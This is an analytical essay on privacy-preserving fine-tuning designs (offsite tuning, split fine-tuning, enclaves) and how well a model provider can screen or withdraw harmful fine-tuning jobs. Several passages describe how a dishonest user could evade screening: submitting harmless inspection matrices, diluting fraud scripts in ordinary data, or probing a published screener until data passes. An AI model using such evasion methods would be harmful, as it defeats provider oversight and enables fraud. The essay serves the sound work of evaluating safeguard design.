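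The two results are compatible. Standard defences look for updates that differ from the others, whereas Tao and colleagues' classifier learned from labelled examples of harmful and harmless training. But those examples came from the same four datasets (two harmful, two harmless) as the updates in the experiments. The researchers kept the texts separate, but the classifier may still have partly learned to recognise the datasets. Patient records don't resemble any of these datasets, so nobody knows how it would classify the hospital's adapter.

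Some of the method's limitations matter less in offsite tuning. The classifier needs every participant to start from the same random LoRA values, but a provider that sends out the adapter can choose those values. The classifier also transfers poorly between models, but the provider can train one for its own model. Other limitations matter more. The method classifies updates after a few training steps, while an offsite adapter arrives fully trained. The most consistent version also requires each participant to train a second set of LoRA matrices only for inspection, and a dishonest user could train that set on harmless text.

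The provider could instead repair the plug-in model without deciding whether the user meant harm. Ye and colleagues' server generated harmful questions with safe answers, mixed in ordinary questions, and briefly fine-tuned the combined model on them. This raised the model's safety rate by up to 69 points. A hospital whose training had accidentally weakened the model's refusals would probably welcome this, as long as its reports didn't get worse. The experiments did not test whether the repair would remove a skill that a user had deliberately hidden behind a password.

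### What a provider can screen in split fine-tuning

In split fine-tuning, the provider can stop a job or withdraw a finished model at any time by refusing to process the user's activations, but it is harder for the provider to find out whether it has a reason to do so.

One way to check for harmful jobs is to reconstruct the user's text from the activations. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) describes one such method, ActInv, as an attack on split inference. A provider that recovered the training text with such a method could screen it as a hosted service does. But it would also have read the hospital's records, so the hospital would have gained nothing by keeping them on its own machine.

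A less intrusive screener would try to recognise only the subject of the text. Liu and colleagues' survey of split learning covers property inference, which extracts a single attribute, such as an author's political leaning or the mood of a text. They report that this is typically easier than reconstructing the text and less affected by existing defences. The method they describe changes the training to make the attribute easier to detect, and an honest provider would have to disclose that change. A provider could also repurpose a fraud detector to detect a particular diagnosis.

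The noise that protects honest users would not necessarily stop a provider from screening for harmful jobs. It can hide each record without hiding the subject of the whole dataset, because the provider can combine weak evidence from many records. Suppose a classifier working on noisy activations flags 60% of fraud scripts and 40% of harmless texts. It would be nearly useless for judging one text, but it would flag about 600 texts in a dataset of 1,000 fraud scripts, compared with about 400 in a harmless dataset of the same size. Chance would normally change either number by only about 15.

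A dishonest user could defeat this screener by mixing a few fraud scripts into ordinary text. If only 50 of the 1,000 examples were fraudulent, the classifier would flag about 410, too close to 400 for anyone to notice the difference. Yet those 50 examples may well be enough to change a model's behaviour.

Stronger protection would make screening harder still. In tests by Jin and colleagues, PrivPair's disguise protected the data even from an attacker who knew the user's layers after every training step. It would make a fraudster's data as hard for the provider to read as a hospital's. A screener trained on ordinary activations might fail completely unless the provider could obtain disguised examples to train it on.

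None of the split fine-tuning experiments described here tested a screener for harmful jobs, with or without noise. Designers have mostly had other goals. *Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* describes a conflict between the provider's intellectual property, the client's privacy and the cost of tuning, and does not mention refusing harmful jobs. The defences in Liu and colleagues' survey mostly protect the user's data or detect sabotage.

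The nearest of those defences is SafeSplit, which helps a server catch participants who plant backdoors. The server compares its own layers before and after each participant's turn, and restores an earlier version if it finds unusual changes in their values or in the direction of training. SafeSplit could stop one hospital from damaging a model that others share. It would be less useful when a single customer tunes its own copy, because the provider would have no other participants for comparison. It would also find nothing if the provider's layers were frozen.

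The provider can test the finished model if all the trained parameters are in the provider's layers. In a U-shaped split where the user trains the first and last layers, the user has to send those layers to the provider for the test. A dishonest user could send harmless layers and go on using the harmful ones. The provider can prevent this by serving the model only if it runs every layer itself, but it would then see every request and every report.

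### Screening inside an enclave

An enclave allows software to read the data without letting any person do so. The hospital and the provider can therefore add checks to the training program they agree on. A screened job might run like this:

1. Before releasing the key to its records, the hospital, or someone it trusts, reads the screening code and confirms that it can report only a verdict.
2. The screener reads every training example. If too many break the agreed rules, the program deletes the records and stops.
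3. If the data passes, the program trains the adapter on exactly those examples.
4. The program asks the finished model a set of test questions and scores the answers.
5. If the model passes, the program makes it available and signs a statement of which checks it ran.

The third step prevents a user from submitting one dataset for screening and training on another. It also stops the user from editing the adapter by hand after training. Offsite tuning gives the provider no assurance against either.

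*Attestable Audits* (2025) provides some evidence that the last two steps are practical. In its protocol, auditors and model providers load a model, audit code and test questions into an enclave, which runs the tests and signs the results. A public registry then publishes the results so users can check that they are using the model that passed. The model and the questions stay confidential. The researchers' prototype ran typical benchmarks on Llama-3.1. It audited a finished model, so it does not show how well an enclave could screen training data, although the hardware would protect that step in the same way.

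The program could also limit the side effects of training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* tests four ways for a hosting provider to stop narrow fine-tuning from making a model misbehave more generally. The best one mixed ordinary examples into the training data, selected by the difference in how well a well-behaved model and a misaligned one predict them. An enclave could enforce this mixing, whereas a user doing offsite tuning could leave it out. But the defences were meant to preserve the narrow behaviour even when it was bad, so one that succeeded by that standard could still leave a fraudster with a model that writes good fraud scripts.

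The screener's verdict can reveal something about the records. If the hospital cannot see the screener's rules, a curious provider could add a rule that fails any dataset mentioning a certain patient. A single pass or fail reveals at most one bit of information per job, but a separate result for each of 13 categories could reveal up to 13 bits. The hospital can reduce this risk by insisting on published rules and a limit on the number of results. But published rules also help a fraudster, who can keep altering a dataset and testing it on a copy of the screener until it passes.

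### False alarms and fixed rules

False alarms are harder to correct when nobody at the provider can look at the data. Suppose one job in 200 is harmful, and a screener stops 95% of harmful jobs and 2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 jobs, it would stop about 48 harmful ones and 199 harmless ones, so about four out of five refusals would be mistakes. At a hosted service, staff could read the rejected files. If the job ran in an enclave, the hospital would have to accept the refusal, change its data, or show the disputed records to an outsider.

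The program could tell the hospital, and no one else, which records caused the problem. Staff who already have access to those records could then remove or explain them. But a fraudster would get the same help and could rewrite the scripts until they passed. Limiting the number of attempts would slow this down but would also affect honest customers with difficult data.

The provider also has to set the rules before it sees the job. If a new kind of fraud appears a month later, the provider cannot update the screener without the hospital noticing, because any change to the program alters its fingerprint. The hospital would have to inspect and approve the new version. The parties could agree in advance to accept certain updates, such as new test questions signed by an auditor, but the hospital would then have to trust the auditor with part of the program.

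Once the enclave has the weights, the provider can stop it only if the program lets the provider do so. For example, the program could require new permission from the provider every day. If the enclave were at the hospital, this would be the provider's main way to withdraw the model, and it would require an outside connection. A user who broke the enclave's hardware protection would escape all of these controls.

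### A hospital and a fraudster

Suppose an enclave service receives two encrypted files. One contains a hospital's records, including notes from its emergency and psychiatric wards. The other contains phone scripts for callers pretending to work for a bank. The provider can't tell the files apart until the enclave decrypts them.

A screener that looked only for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, the four categories Microsoft uses, could reject the hospital's file because it describes stabbings and overdoses. It could also accept the fraud scripts, which are polite and mention nothing worse than a problem with a customer's account. Changing the threshold would not help, because a stricter screener would be more likely to reject the hospital's file and a more lenient one would still accept the scripts.

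A better rule would be based on what the model is learning to write. Each training example has an input and a desired output. The outputs are medical reports in the hospital's file and the scripts in the fraudster's. A bank training a model to detect fraud might use the same scripts as inputs, with "fraud" as the output, so a rule based only on the outputs could allow the bank's job and block the fraudster's.

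The fraudster could respond by making the scripts look more ordinary. A real bank also trains its staff to greet customers, confirm their identity and warn them about suspicious payments. The fraudster's version is criminal because the caller does not work for the bank. The scripts need not show this, and if they don't, no screener can reliably detect it from the data.

The provider therefore also needs evidence from outside the file. It could check that the first customer is a real hospital and ask the second to prove that it works for a bank. These checks would not stop someone who had stolen a hospital's account, but screening could help catch them, since a file of phone scripts from a hospital would be suspicious in itself. The enclave could report the mismatch without revealing any text.

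The enclave could also sign a record linking the customer, a fingerprint of the data and the finished adapter. If victims later reported fraud, an investigator could demand the original file and check it against the fingerprint. The customer might claim to have deleted the file, but could not substitute a harmless one.

With offsite tuning, neither file would reach the provider. The hospital would return an adapter, which the provider could test by asking the plug-in model to write a fraudulent phone script, but the fraudster might never return one. In split fine-tuning, a subject classifier might distinguish the two files if the activations were only lightly protected, but would do so much less reliably if both customers used a strong disguise.

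### Powers kept and lost

The table shows how the six points of refusal apply to each design. In offsite tuning, the powers over a finished model apply only if the user returns the adapter.

| Power | Offsite tuning | Split fine-tuning | Enclave fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Turn away a customer** | Kept, and the only power over a user who keeps the emulator | Kept | Kept, by withholding the key to the weights |
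| **Reject the data** | Lost | Kept if the provider can interpret the activations; weakened or lost if the user disguises them well | Kept in software only, under rules agreed in advance |
| **Halt training** | Lost | Kept, but the provider may have little evidence to act on | Kept only if the program allows it, or if the provider operates the machine |
| **Reject the finished adapter** | Kept for the plug-in model; lost for the emulator | Kept if the provider holds all the trained parts; otherwise depends on the user's honesty | Kept, through tests in the agreed program |
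| **Decline to serve the model** | Kept for the plug-in model; lost for the emulator | Kept, though in a U-shaped split the provider sees activations instead of text | Kept, through filters in the agreed program |
| **Withdraw the model later** | Kept for the plug-in model; lost for the emulator | Kept, because the model needs the provider's layers | Kept if the provider operates the machine; elsewhere, only if the program needs renewed permission |

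## Computing, delay and network costs

With hosted fine-tuning, the provider does all the computing and charges the user for it. Suppose a hospital wants to train a model on 10,000 records of 2,048 word-pieces each, going through them three times. The provider would process about 61 million word-pieces, but the hospital would upload only about 80 MB of text, at roughly four characters per word-piece. Offsite tuning moves most of the computing to the hospital's own GPUs. Split fine-tuning leaves most of it with the provider, but the two sides may exchange terabytes of activations and gradients. An enclave job runs on one machine, usually more slowly than without protection, and whoever rents or owns the machine pays for the extra time.

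### Offsite tuning on the user's GPU

Xiao and colleagues measured training speed and peak memory on a single A6000 workstation GPU that processed one sequence of 512 word-pieces at a time.

| | GPT2-XL, word-pieces per second | GPT2-XL, memory | OPT-1.3B, word-pieces per second | OPT-1.3B, memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model, all weights trained | 957 | 39.9 GB | 1,316 | 30.5 GB |
| Full model, LoRA | 1,992 | 17.1 GB | 3,379 | 12.5 GB |
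| Offsite tuning, whole adapter layers | 4,905 | 9.0 GB | 5,207 | 9.3 GB |
| Offsite tuning, LoRA | 6,257 | 7.2 GB | 8,525 | 6.2 GB |

The paper's main efficiency claim, a 6.5-fold speedup with 5.6 times less memory, comes from comparing the first and last rows for GPT2-XL. Much of that improvement comes from LoRA, which is also available to a user with the full model. Compared with LoRA on the full model, offsite tuning with LoRA was 3.1 times as fast for GPT2-XL and 2.5 times as fast for OPT-1.3B.

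Offsite tuning needed 42% as much memory for GPT2-XL and 50% as much for OPT-1.3B. These percentages almost exactly match the share of layers the user receives, which is 20 of 48 for GPT2-XL and 12 of 24 for OPT-1.3B. If the pattern holds for OPT-6.7B, where the user receives 22 of 32 layers, offsite tuning would still need about 69% as much memory.

At the measured speeds, fine-tuning GPT2-XL on the hospital's 61 million word-pieces would take about 2.7 hours with offsite tuning and LoRA, and 8.6 hours with LoRA on the full model. Larger batches would probably make both faster. If the hospital tried five learning rates, as Xiao and colleagues did, the offsite runs would take about 14 hours in total.

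### The provider's emulators and adapters

Sending out an emulator takes little time. The one for OPT-6.7B would be less than 10 GB at two bytes per weight, which a 1 gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in under 80 seconds.

Making an emulator takes almost no computing if the provider only drops layers, but distillation takes a significant amount. Xiao and colleagues describe it as a small fraction of the computing needed for pre-training, but warn that it may be too much for larger models.

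By a rough count, a commercial provider could probably afford to distill an emulator. Running a word-piece forward through a model takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and the backward pass takes about four more, so pre-training takes six. To distill an emulator 40% as large as the middle section, the provider runs the original forward (two operations per original weight) and trains the emulator (0.4 × 6, or 2.4). That makes 4.4 operations, so each word-piece takes about three-quarters as much computing as in pre-training. A provider that distilled on 1% as much text as it had used for pre-training would spend about 0.7% as much on computing, or about $700,000 for a model that cost $100 million to pre-train.

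One emulator can serve every customer, but the provider has to make another for each new base model. It would also have to distill each extra emulator size separately, unless it used ScaleOT or GradOT.

The provider also has to store each customer's adapter. At two bytes per weight, a complete tuned copy of OPT-1.3B takes 2.4 GB, the four trained layers take 400 MB, and LoRA matrices in those layers take 1.2 MB. For 10,000 customers, the totals are 24 TB, 4 TB and 12 GB respectively. All the customers can share one copy of the frozen middle section.

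### Traffic in split fine-tuning

For a model that uses 4,096 numbers for each word-piece, at two bytes per number, one record's activations or gradients take up

$$2{,}048 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 16.8 \text{ MB}$$

each time they cross the network. The U-shaped split has four crossings, which makes 67 MB per record. With 10,000 records and three passes, the total is about 2 TB. A connection of 1 gigabit per second would take 4.5 hours to carry it, even if both sides did their computing instantly. The two-part split would need half as much. Either way, the traffic is tiny compared with VeilTune's secure multi-party training, which exchanged nearly 50 MB per word-piece where the U-shaped split exchanges about 33 KB.

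How much this matters depends mostly on the hospital's connection. At 10 gigabits per second, the transfer would take 27 minutes. At average mobile speeds in Hong Kong, 30.6 megabits per second up and 166.8 down, it would take three and a half days. The hospital would have to repeat the whole transfer for each additional learning rate it tried.

The traffic also costs the provider money, because its GPUs sit idle while data is in transit unless they can work on another batch or another customer's job. The provider still does most of the computing. In the Llama-3.1-8B split described earlier, the user runs only six of the 32 layers.

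If the user's first layers are frozen, the provider doesn't need to return the last gradient. The activations from those layers are also the same in every pass, as long as training adds nothing random to them, so the user can send them once and the provider can store them. Over three passes, these two changes would reduce crossings per record from 12 to seven.

Network latency, the time a message takes to travel, adds little to training time. With eight records per batch, the hospital's job takes 3,750 steps, each with two round trips. At 50 milliseconds per round trip, the total delay is about six minutes.

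The delay is more noticeable when the hospital uses the finished model. Each word-piece requires a round trip through the provider's layers, and the model can't start on the next one until that trip is complete. At 50 milliseconds per round trip, it could produce at most 20 word-pieces per second. Network delay would add 25 seconds to a report of 500 word-pieces, whereas a hosted model could write the whole report on the provider's machine and send it in a single message.

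### What compression saves

Compression can reduce the traffic a lot, especially in long training runs. LoRA changes a model gradually, so a record's activations differ only slightly from one pass to the next. In *SplitLite* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), both sides therefore keep the previous activations and exchange only the difference. *SplitLite* approximates this difference as the product of two thin matrices, much as LoRA does with changes to weights, and stores their numbers in four or eight bits.

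For a record with $S$ word-pieces and $E$ numbers per word-piece, an approximation of rank $k$ takes $k(S+E)$ numbers instead of $SE$. At rank 16, which SplitLite uses for activations, one of the hospital's records would need about 98,000 numbers instead of 8.4 million. Gradients need twice the rank.

In tests on four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, SplitLite reduced total traffic to between 11.4% and 19.1% of the uncompressed amount. For Llama-3.2-3B on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, traffic fell from 437 to 83 gibibytes. Two earlier compression methods reduced traffic only to about 40% of the uncompressed amount.

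Accuracy with compression was the same as or higher than without it in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, and 0.3 points lower in the other. One model gained 3.8 points, which is more likely due to variation between training runs than to compression. All three tasks involve classifying pairs of sentences, so the results don't show whether a model could learn to write long reports this way. A long record's activations might also change in more complicated ways between passes, in which case a rank-16 approximation would lose more information.

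The hospital's savings would be smaller than these, because SplitLite sends everything in full on the first pass. That pass is a third of the hospital's three-pass job but only one of 30 in the experiments. If SplitLite worked equally well at both cuts of a U-shaped split, the hospital's traffic would fall from 2 TB to about 0.7 TB, and the transfer would take about 1.5 hours instead of 4.5.

Li and colleagues report that compression cut the time to train Llama-3.2-3B on MNLI from 21.1 hours to 4.5. They measured the computing time on real devices but calculated the transmission time from the Hong Kong mobile speeds. On a faster connection, compression would save less time.

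Each side would also have to store the previous versions, which would take about 670 GB for the hospital's job at two bytes per number. The provider would then hold activations from every patient record, the data that the reconstruction attacks use. Adding noise to hide the records would interfere with the compression, because fresh random noise in each pass would make the differences too irregular for two thin matrices to capture.

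### Why moving data costs more in an enclave

A confidential GPU does arithmetic at almost its normal speed because it works on decrypted numbers. The slowdown comes mainly from encrypting and decrypting data that enters and leaves the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured this on Nvidia's B200 by running the same jobs on the same machine with confidential mode on and off.

Confidential mode slows the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, from about 3.5 microseconds each to 15.7. A test program that imitated a language model needed about 181 commands per step and took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When the program recorded all the commands in advance and sent them as a single bundle, known as a CUDA graph, the slowdown was only 4%.

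Moving data between the processor and the GPU is also slower. Only about one processor core at a time encrypts data for each GPU, so adding more cores doesn't help. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured a drop from 55.3 to 5.8 gigabytes per second on the older H100. At the lower speed, loading an 8-billion-parameter model of 16 GB would take about 2.8 seconds instead of 0.3. That hardly matters if the model stays on the GPU for hours, but it matters a great deal if the software keeps moving parts of the model in and out.

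Finally, encryption slows the connections between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed direct transfers between B200s by 11% to 18% and made small messages take about four times as long to arrive.

Confidential mode doesn't increase power use. It sets aside only 700 MB of the B200's 183 GB of memory. Schambach and colleagues checked the hardware's attestation reports in about 1.2 seconds, with the checking service on the same machine. That delay is negligible for a job that takes hours. But confidential mode disables some of the tools engineers use to find out why a program is slow, so setting up an efficient job may take longer.

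### Training inside an enclave

In Asad and Grunseid's training runs on eight B200s, confidential mode lengthened each step by 13% for a 41-billion-parameter model, from 13.95 to 15.8 seconds, and by 11% for a mixture-of-experts model of about 43 billion parameters. The paper gives the slowdown in training as 10% to 13%, but this range excludes another run of the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit arithmetic, in which confidential mode lengthened each step by 24%.

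The paper attributes the entire training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs, which have to combine their partial results at every step. Its measurements suggest that this can't fully explain the slowdown in the 8-bit run. The speed of one of the main combining operations fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second (a loss of 16%, although the paper's table lists 10%). The operation therefore took about 19% longer, and even a training step that did nothing else would slow down by only that much. The researchers measured the operation on four GPUs. Encryption may slow it more on eight, or slower commands may account for the rest of the slowdown.

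Neither run used LoRA. LoRA doesn't remove this traffic when each layer is split across several GPUs, because the GPUs still have to combine their activations at every layer. But an 8-billion-parameter model fits easily on one B200, so a hospital tuning a model of that size would avoid traffic between GPUs.

Tan and colleagues measured LoRA fine-tuning on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. Confidential mode lowered training speed by 14.0% for OPT-13B and 36.2% for OPT-30B, so the same job would take about 16% or 57% longer. These figures are probably high for a well-planned job, because the researchers chose the largest batches they could so that the GPU would run out of memory and have to exchange data with the processor's memory. OPT-30B's weights alone take up 60 GB, so training it required exchanging more data.

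A hospital could reduce the slowdown by using smaller batches or a GPU with more memory. PipeLLM reduces it by predicting which data the GPU will need next and encrypting that data in advance. In tests of both fine-tuning and running finished models, PipeLLM kept the loss of speed below 19.6%.

### Why studies of finished models disagree

Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode reduces a finished model's speed by 1% to 3% with well-configured software and by 30% to 40% with standard software. The difference comes mainly from the small task of copying newly generated word-pieces from the GPU to the processor after each step. Normally the GPU starts the next step during the copying, but in confidential mode it has to wait. With standard software, an 8-billion-parameter model lost 34% to 39% of its speed.

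The researchers then changed the software so that the copying no longer delayed the GPU, and lost less than 1% in most of their tests on one GPU. But those tests used a 72-billion-parameter model, which takes longer per step and so is less affected by a fixed delay, so the software changes don't explain the whole improvement. In a more direct comparison, the changes reduced the time per word-piece from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, about the same as without confidential mode.

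Both researchers give their affiliation as Confidential.ai, a name that suggests a commercial interest in showing that confidential computing adds little overhead. The paper reports the high figures as well as the low ones. Still, a customer should not expect the low figures by default, because the changes were not yet standard in the software most companies use to run models.

Schambach and colleagues' results are close to the figures for standard software. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on an H200 and measured a speed overhead of 62.8% for the smallest batches and 35.0% for the largest. EnclaveX's own additions made no measurable difference, so the overhead came from the hardware's confidential mode and the software around it.

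*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller loss of 4% to 8% for Llama2-7B on an H100. The two models are about the same size, so the gap is harder to explain. Schambach and colleagues used a GPU with faster memory and stored the weights in eight bits. Both shorten each step, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the total time, but this may not account for the whole difference. The low H100 figure applies only to a single GPU. Chrapek and colleagues report that the direct connections between H100s are unprotected, so a confidential job has to send data between GPUs through the CPU, which is much slower.

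*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) also tested an H100, which took turns running three models. The GPU handled 45% to 70% more requests without confidential mode, mainly because models loaded faster without encryption. A provider that ran a separate, complete tuned model for each customer could have the same problem. With LoRA, it could keep one base model on the GPU and swap only the small adapters.

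The table converts these results to the extra time the same work would take in confidential mode. For Schambach and colleagues, it uses the measured time between word-pieces.

| Study | GPU | Work | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 11–13%; 24% with 8-bit arithmetic |
| Tan and colleagues | One H100 | LoRA fine-tuning of OPT-13B and OPT-30B, with memory exchange | 16% and 57% |
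| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Running models, modified software | 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Running an 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | 52–64% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Running an 8-billion-parameter model | 35–74% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Running a 7-billion-parameter model | 5–8% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Running three models in turn | 45–70% |

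The loss also depends on the length of the answers. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 14.4% when the model wrote 256 word-pieces per answer, and 1.1% when it wrote 2,048. Processing the prompt requires a lot of traffic between GPUs, and a longer answer spreads that overhead over more word-pieces. A hospital drafting full reports would therefore lose less than one using the model to sort records into categories.

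### What the extra time costs

If a confidential machine costs the same per hour as an ordinary one, a training job that normally costs $1,000 would cost about $1,130 with a 13% slowdown, or $1,570 with the largest slowdown in the LoRA tests. A cloud company may charge more for confidential machines. In the cloud, the hospital would pay for the machines directly or through the provider's price. To run the enclave on its own premises, the hospital would have to buy the hardware, at about $30,000 per H100.

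The hospital may not need a confidential GPU to run a small finished model. Chrapek and colleagues found that, at Google's spot prices (discounted rates for spare machines), Llama2-7B could cost up to twice as much per word-piece on a confidential H100 as in an enclave on an ordinary processor. The processor was cheaper when it handled a few short requests at a time, but it lost this advantage with about 128 requests at once or with longer prompts. It might suit a department that drafts one report at a time from short notes, but long patient histories would favour the GPU.

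## Whether these designs can replace open weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, change it and run it on their own machines, and the developer can never take those copies back. If people want the weights mainly so they can adapt the model, and a provider can let them do that while keeping the weights, publishing looks like an unnecessary risk. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

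1. People want open weights chiefly in order to customize models.
2. To customize a model, they need only a way to train it.
3. A provider can offer that without handing over the weights.
4. So developers do not need to release weights.

### The case for access without release

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes a broader case for keeping weights private. It points out that a model is both information that people can copy and study, and a tool that they can run on the right computer to write essays or sort posts. A developer can let people use the model without letting them copy or study its weights. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building.

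He doesn't think developers can get the same result by publishing only part of a system, because anyone who knows enough to use a model well also knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could do nothing with the model until they found substitute code online, which then gave them full use of it.

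Under structured access, the developer decides who may use a model and for what, and stops users from bypassing those limits by modifying or copying it. Users would fine-tune the model indirectly, with the developer vetting each change they propose. Shevlane expects this to recover some of the advantages of open source, but doesn't claim it would recover all of them.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed published work and interviewed researchers to find out how much access safety research needs. Some researchers had dropped projects because they could not get suitable access to the most capable models. The paper recommends special interfaces that let trusted researchers fine-tune models, see the model's scores for each token, and keep using older versions after newer ones come out.

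### The case for release

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, users can customize them further and run them locally, and the developer can neither withdraw them nor monitor their use. The researchers trace both the benefits and the risks of open models to these properties. For example, people can run an open model without sending their data to anyone, which protects a hospital's records but also hides a fraudster's list of victims.

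Some benefits of open weights reach people who never download a model. If many applications depend on one closed model, they may all fail in the same way, whereas users of an open model can change it, which makes its behaviour more varied. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not enough to establish how much open models add to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That judgement dates from early 2024, when Llama 2 was a typical open model, so it is weak evidence about the models developers might release now.

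Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter also signed by Microsoft, Meta and 22 others, makes a more commercial case for open weights. The signatories argue that open weights let organisations control their own data, adapt models to their needs, run them anywhere and avoid depending on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights once released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but answer that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

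Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the opposite view. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), he argues that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update their weights. Each side has money at stake. Axios notes that Nvidia gains from every model that needs its chips, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which signed, as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown.

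### Why organisations choose open models

Some evidence supports the first premise. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* cites a count of more than 151,000 derivatives of Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Developers added roughly 180 to 210 more each day in the first seven months of 2026. But the count includes quantized versions, which are cheaper to run but have had no further training, and it leaves out everyone who downloaded a model and used it unchanged.

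Customization is rarely the main reason people give researchers for choosing a model. In its first report on open-source AI, published in 2026, Mozilla says developers' top reasons were cost and privacy. It also says that 31% of buyers prioritized licensing terms and 26% prioritized ownership. The question seems to have covered models in general, so the answers are only a rough guide to why people choose open ones.

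Other surveys covered open models directly. A Linux Foundation study found that nearly half of the organisations adopted open-source AI specifically to save money, according to Tech Newsday's summary, *Open Source AI Adoption Surges With Cost Savings* (2025). McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* lists the attractions as potential cost savings, a deeper understanding of the model and interest from developer communities, and 60% of the decision makers it surveyed reported lower implementation costs.

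Mozilla and the Linux Foundation both promote open source, so they have an interest in high adoption figures. But they have no obvious reason to rank price above customization, and that ranking is the evidence against the premise.

The best survey evidence in its favour is older. Fortune (2024) reported on a survey of companies in which respondents widely mentioned control and customization as well as cost. Many were attracted by being able to fine-tune a model on their own data and then host it themselves. Such a company, like the hospital, wants to adapt the model and requires privacy in doing so, so the two motives don't compete.

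Executives interviewed in July 2026 for Fierce Network's *How should enterprises and telcos think about open weight AI?* put more emphasis on data control, cost and bargaining power with suppliers. One, from the cloud company Vultr, predicted that businesses would use open models for the fifth of their work that is sensitive and leading closed models for the rest.

None of these figures shows how many organisations would give up open weights if they could fine-tune an equally good closed model on the same terms, and the substitution argument depends on that number. The available evidence shows that customization is an important reason for choosing open models, but not that it is the main one.

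Some findings suggest that many users would be willing to let someone else hold the model. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models* reports a May 2026 survey, conducted with Mozilla, of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. Half used both open and closed models. Of those who used open models, 51% ran them in finished products, compared with 63% for closed models. At large companies the gap was wider, at 57% against 73%. Deployment, maintenance and infrastructure costs were among the most common difficulties with open models, and few developers complained about the models' performance. These developers want what a hosted service provides, and some of them may have chosen open models only because no closed service offered the terms they needed.

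### Tinker and the second premise

Tinker, a service run by Thinking Machines, separates access to training from access to weights. It fine-tunes open models on the company's own machines. Customers write the training program in Python, and Tinker manages scheduling and GPUs, according to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025). The Decoder reports that Tinker uses LoRA, which lets several customers' training runs proceed in parallel.

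Tinker's customers pay to train models whose weights they could download for free, evidently because they lack the hardware or the staff to manage it. This is good support for the second premise, at least for training itself.

Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*, a note for investors, describes downloadable checkpoints as a way to avoid being locked into a hosted service. A customer that tunes Qwen on Tinker can download the LoRA matrices, attach them to its own copy of Qwen and run the model anywhere. Without the base model, the matrices would be useless. Having the base model's weights therefore matters mostly after training, when the customer wants to run, move or keep the model.

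In July 2026, Thinking Machines released the weights of its first model, Inkling, and made it available on Tinker the same day, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. According to the software developer Simon Willison, the company told customers that Inkling wasn't the strongest model available and presented it as a good open base for customization. So a company that specialises in customization judged that customers would rather build on open weights, even though it could have kept its model private. It also had less to lose by releasing the weights than a company with one of the best models would.

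Fine-tuning is only one way to customize a model. Kapoor and colleagues also mention quantization, pruning and merging, which combines several models into one. All three normally require the weights. Kapoor and colleagues describe the adaptation that closed providers allow as more restrictive, more expensive and limited to what the provider has chosen to build.

Some designs would be more restrictive than others. Bucknall and Trager distinguish between ordinary fine-tuning on examples, fine-tuning with a custom loss, and reinforcement learning. The hospital might want a custom loss that heavily penalizes its model for leaving a drug out of a report. In offsite tuning and in a U-shaped split, the hospital calculates the loss itself and could add this penalty without asking anyone. An enclave could apply it only if the agreed program supported it. Reinforcement learning would be easiest in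 an enclave.

A provider may also refuse a customization because it dislikes the result. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that simulated how people behave online, including toxic speech. The researchers needed a model without safety filters because most closed models would have suppressed the output. Being able to refuse such uses is one reason for a provider to keep the weights, but it means that users with training access can make only the customizations the provider approves.

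### Whether providers will offer the access

The third premise is true in a narrow technical sense, because hosted fine-tuning already lets customers train models whose weights they never see. The three designs can add some privacy for the user's data, though each has weaknesses.

In practice, a more serious problem is that providers may not want to offer the access. In April 2026, a customer asked on OpenAI's developer forum why the company was retiring tuned models without offering a way to tune newer ones (*Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?*, 2026). A reply said that fine-tuning itself was not going away, although the GPT-5 family was not on the public list of tunable models. Fifteen days later, OpenAI told customers it was winding the service down.

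A hospital that tuned GPT-4.1 at the last opportunity in January 2027 would have its model for about a week before OpenAI shut it down. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but according to the software company Tessl, OpenAI won't add new models to the fine-tuning service while it winds down, so the hospital couldn't repeat its training on Luna. In another forum thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with tuned versions of GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money and computing had been wasted.

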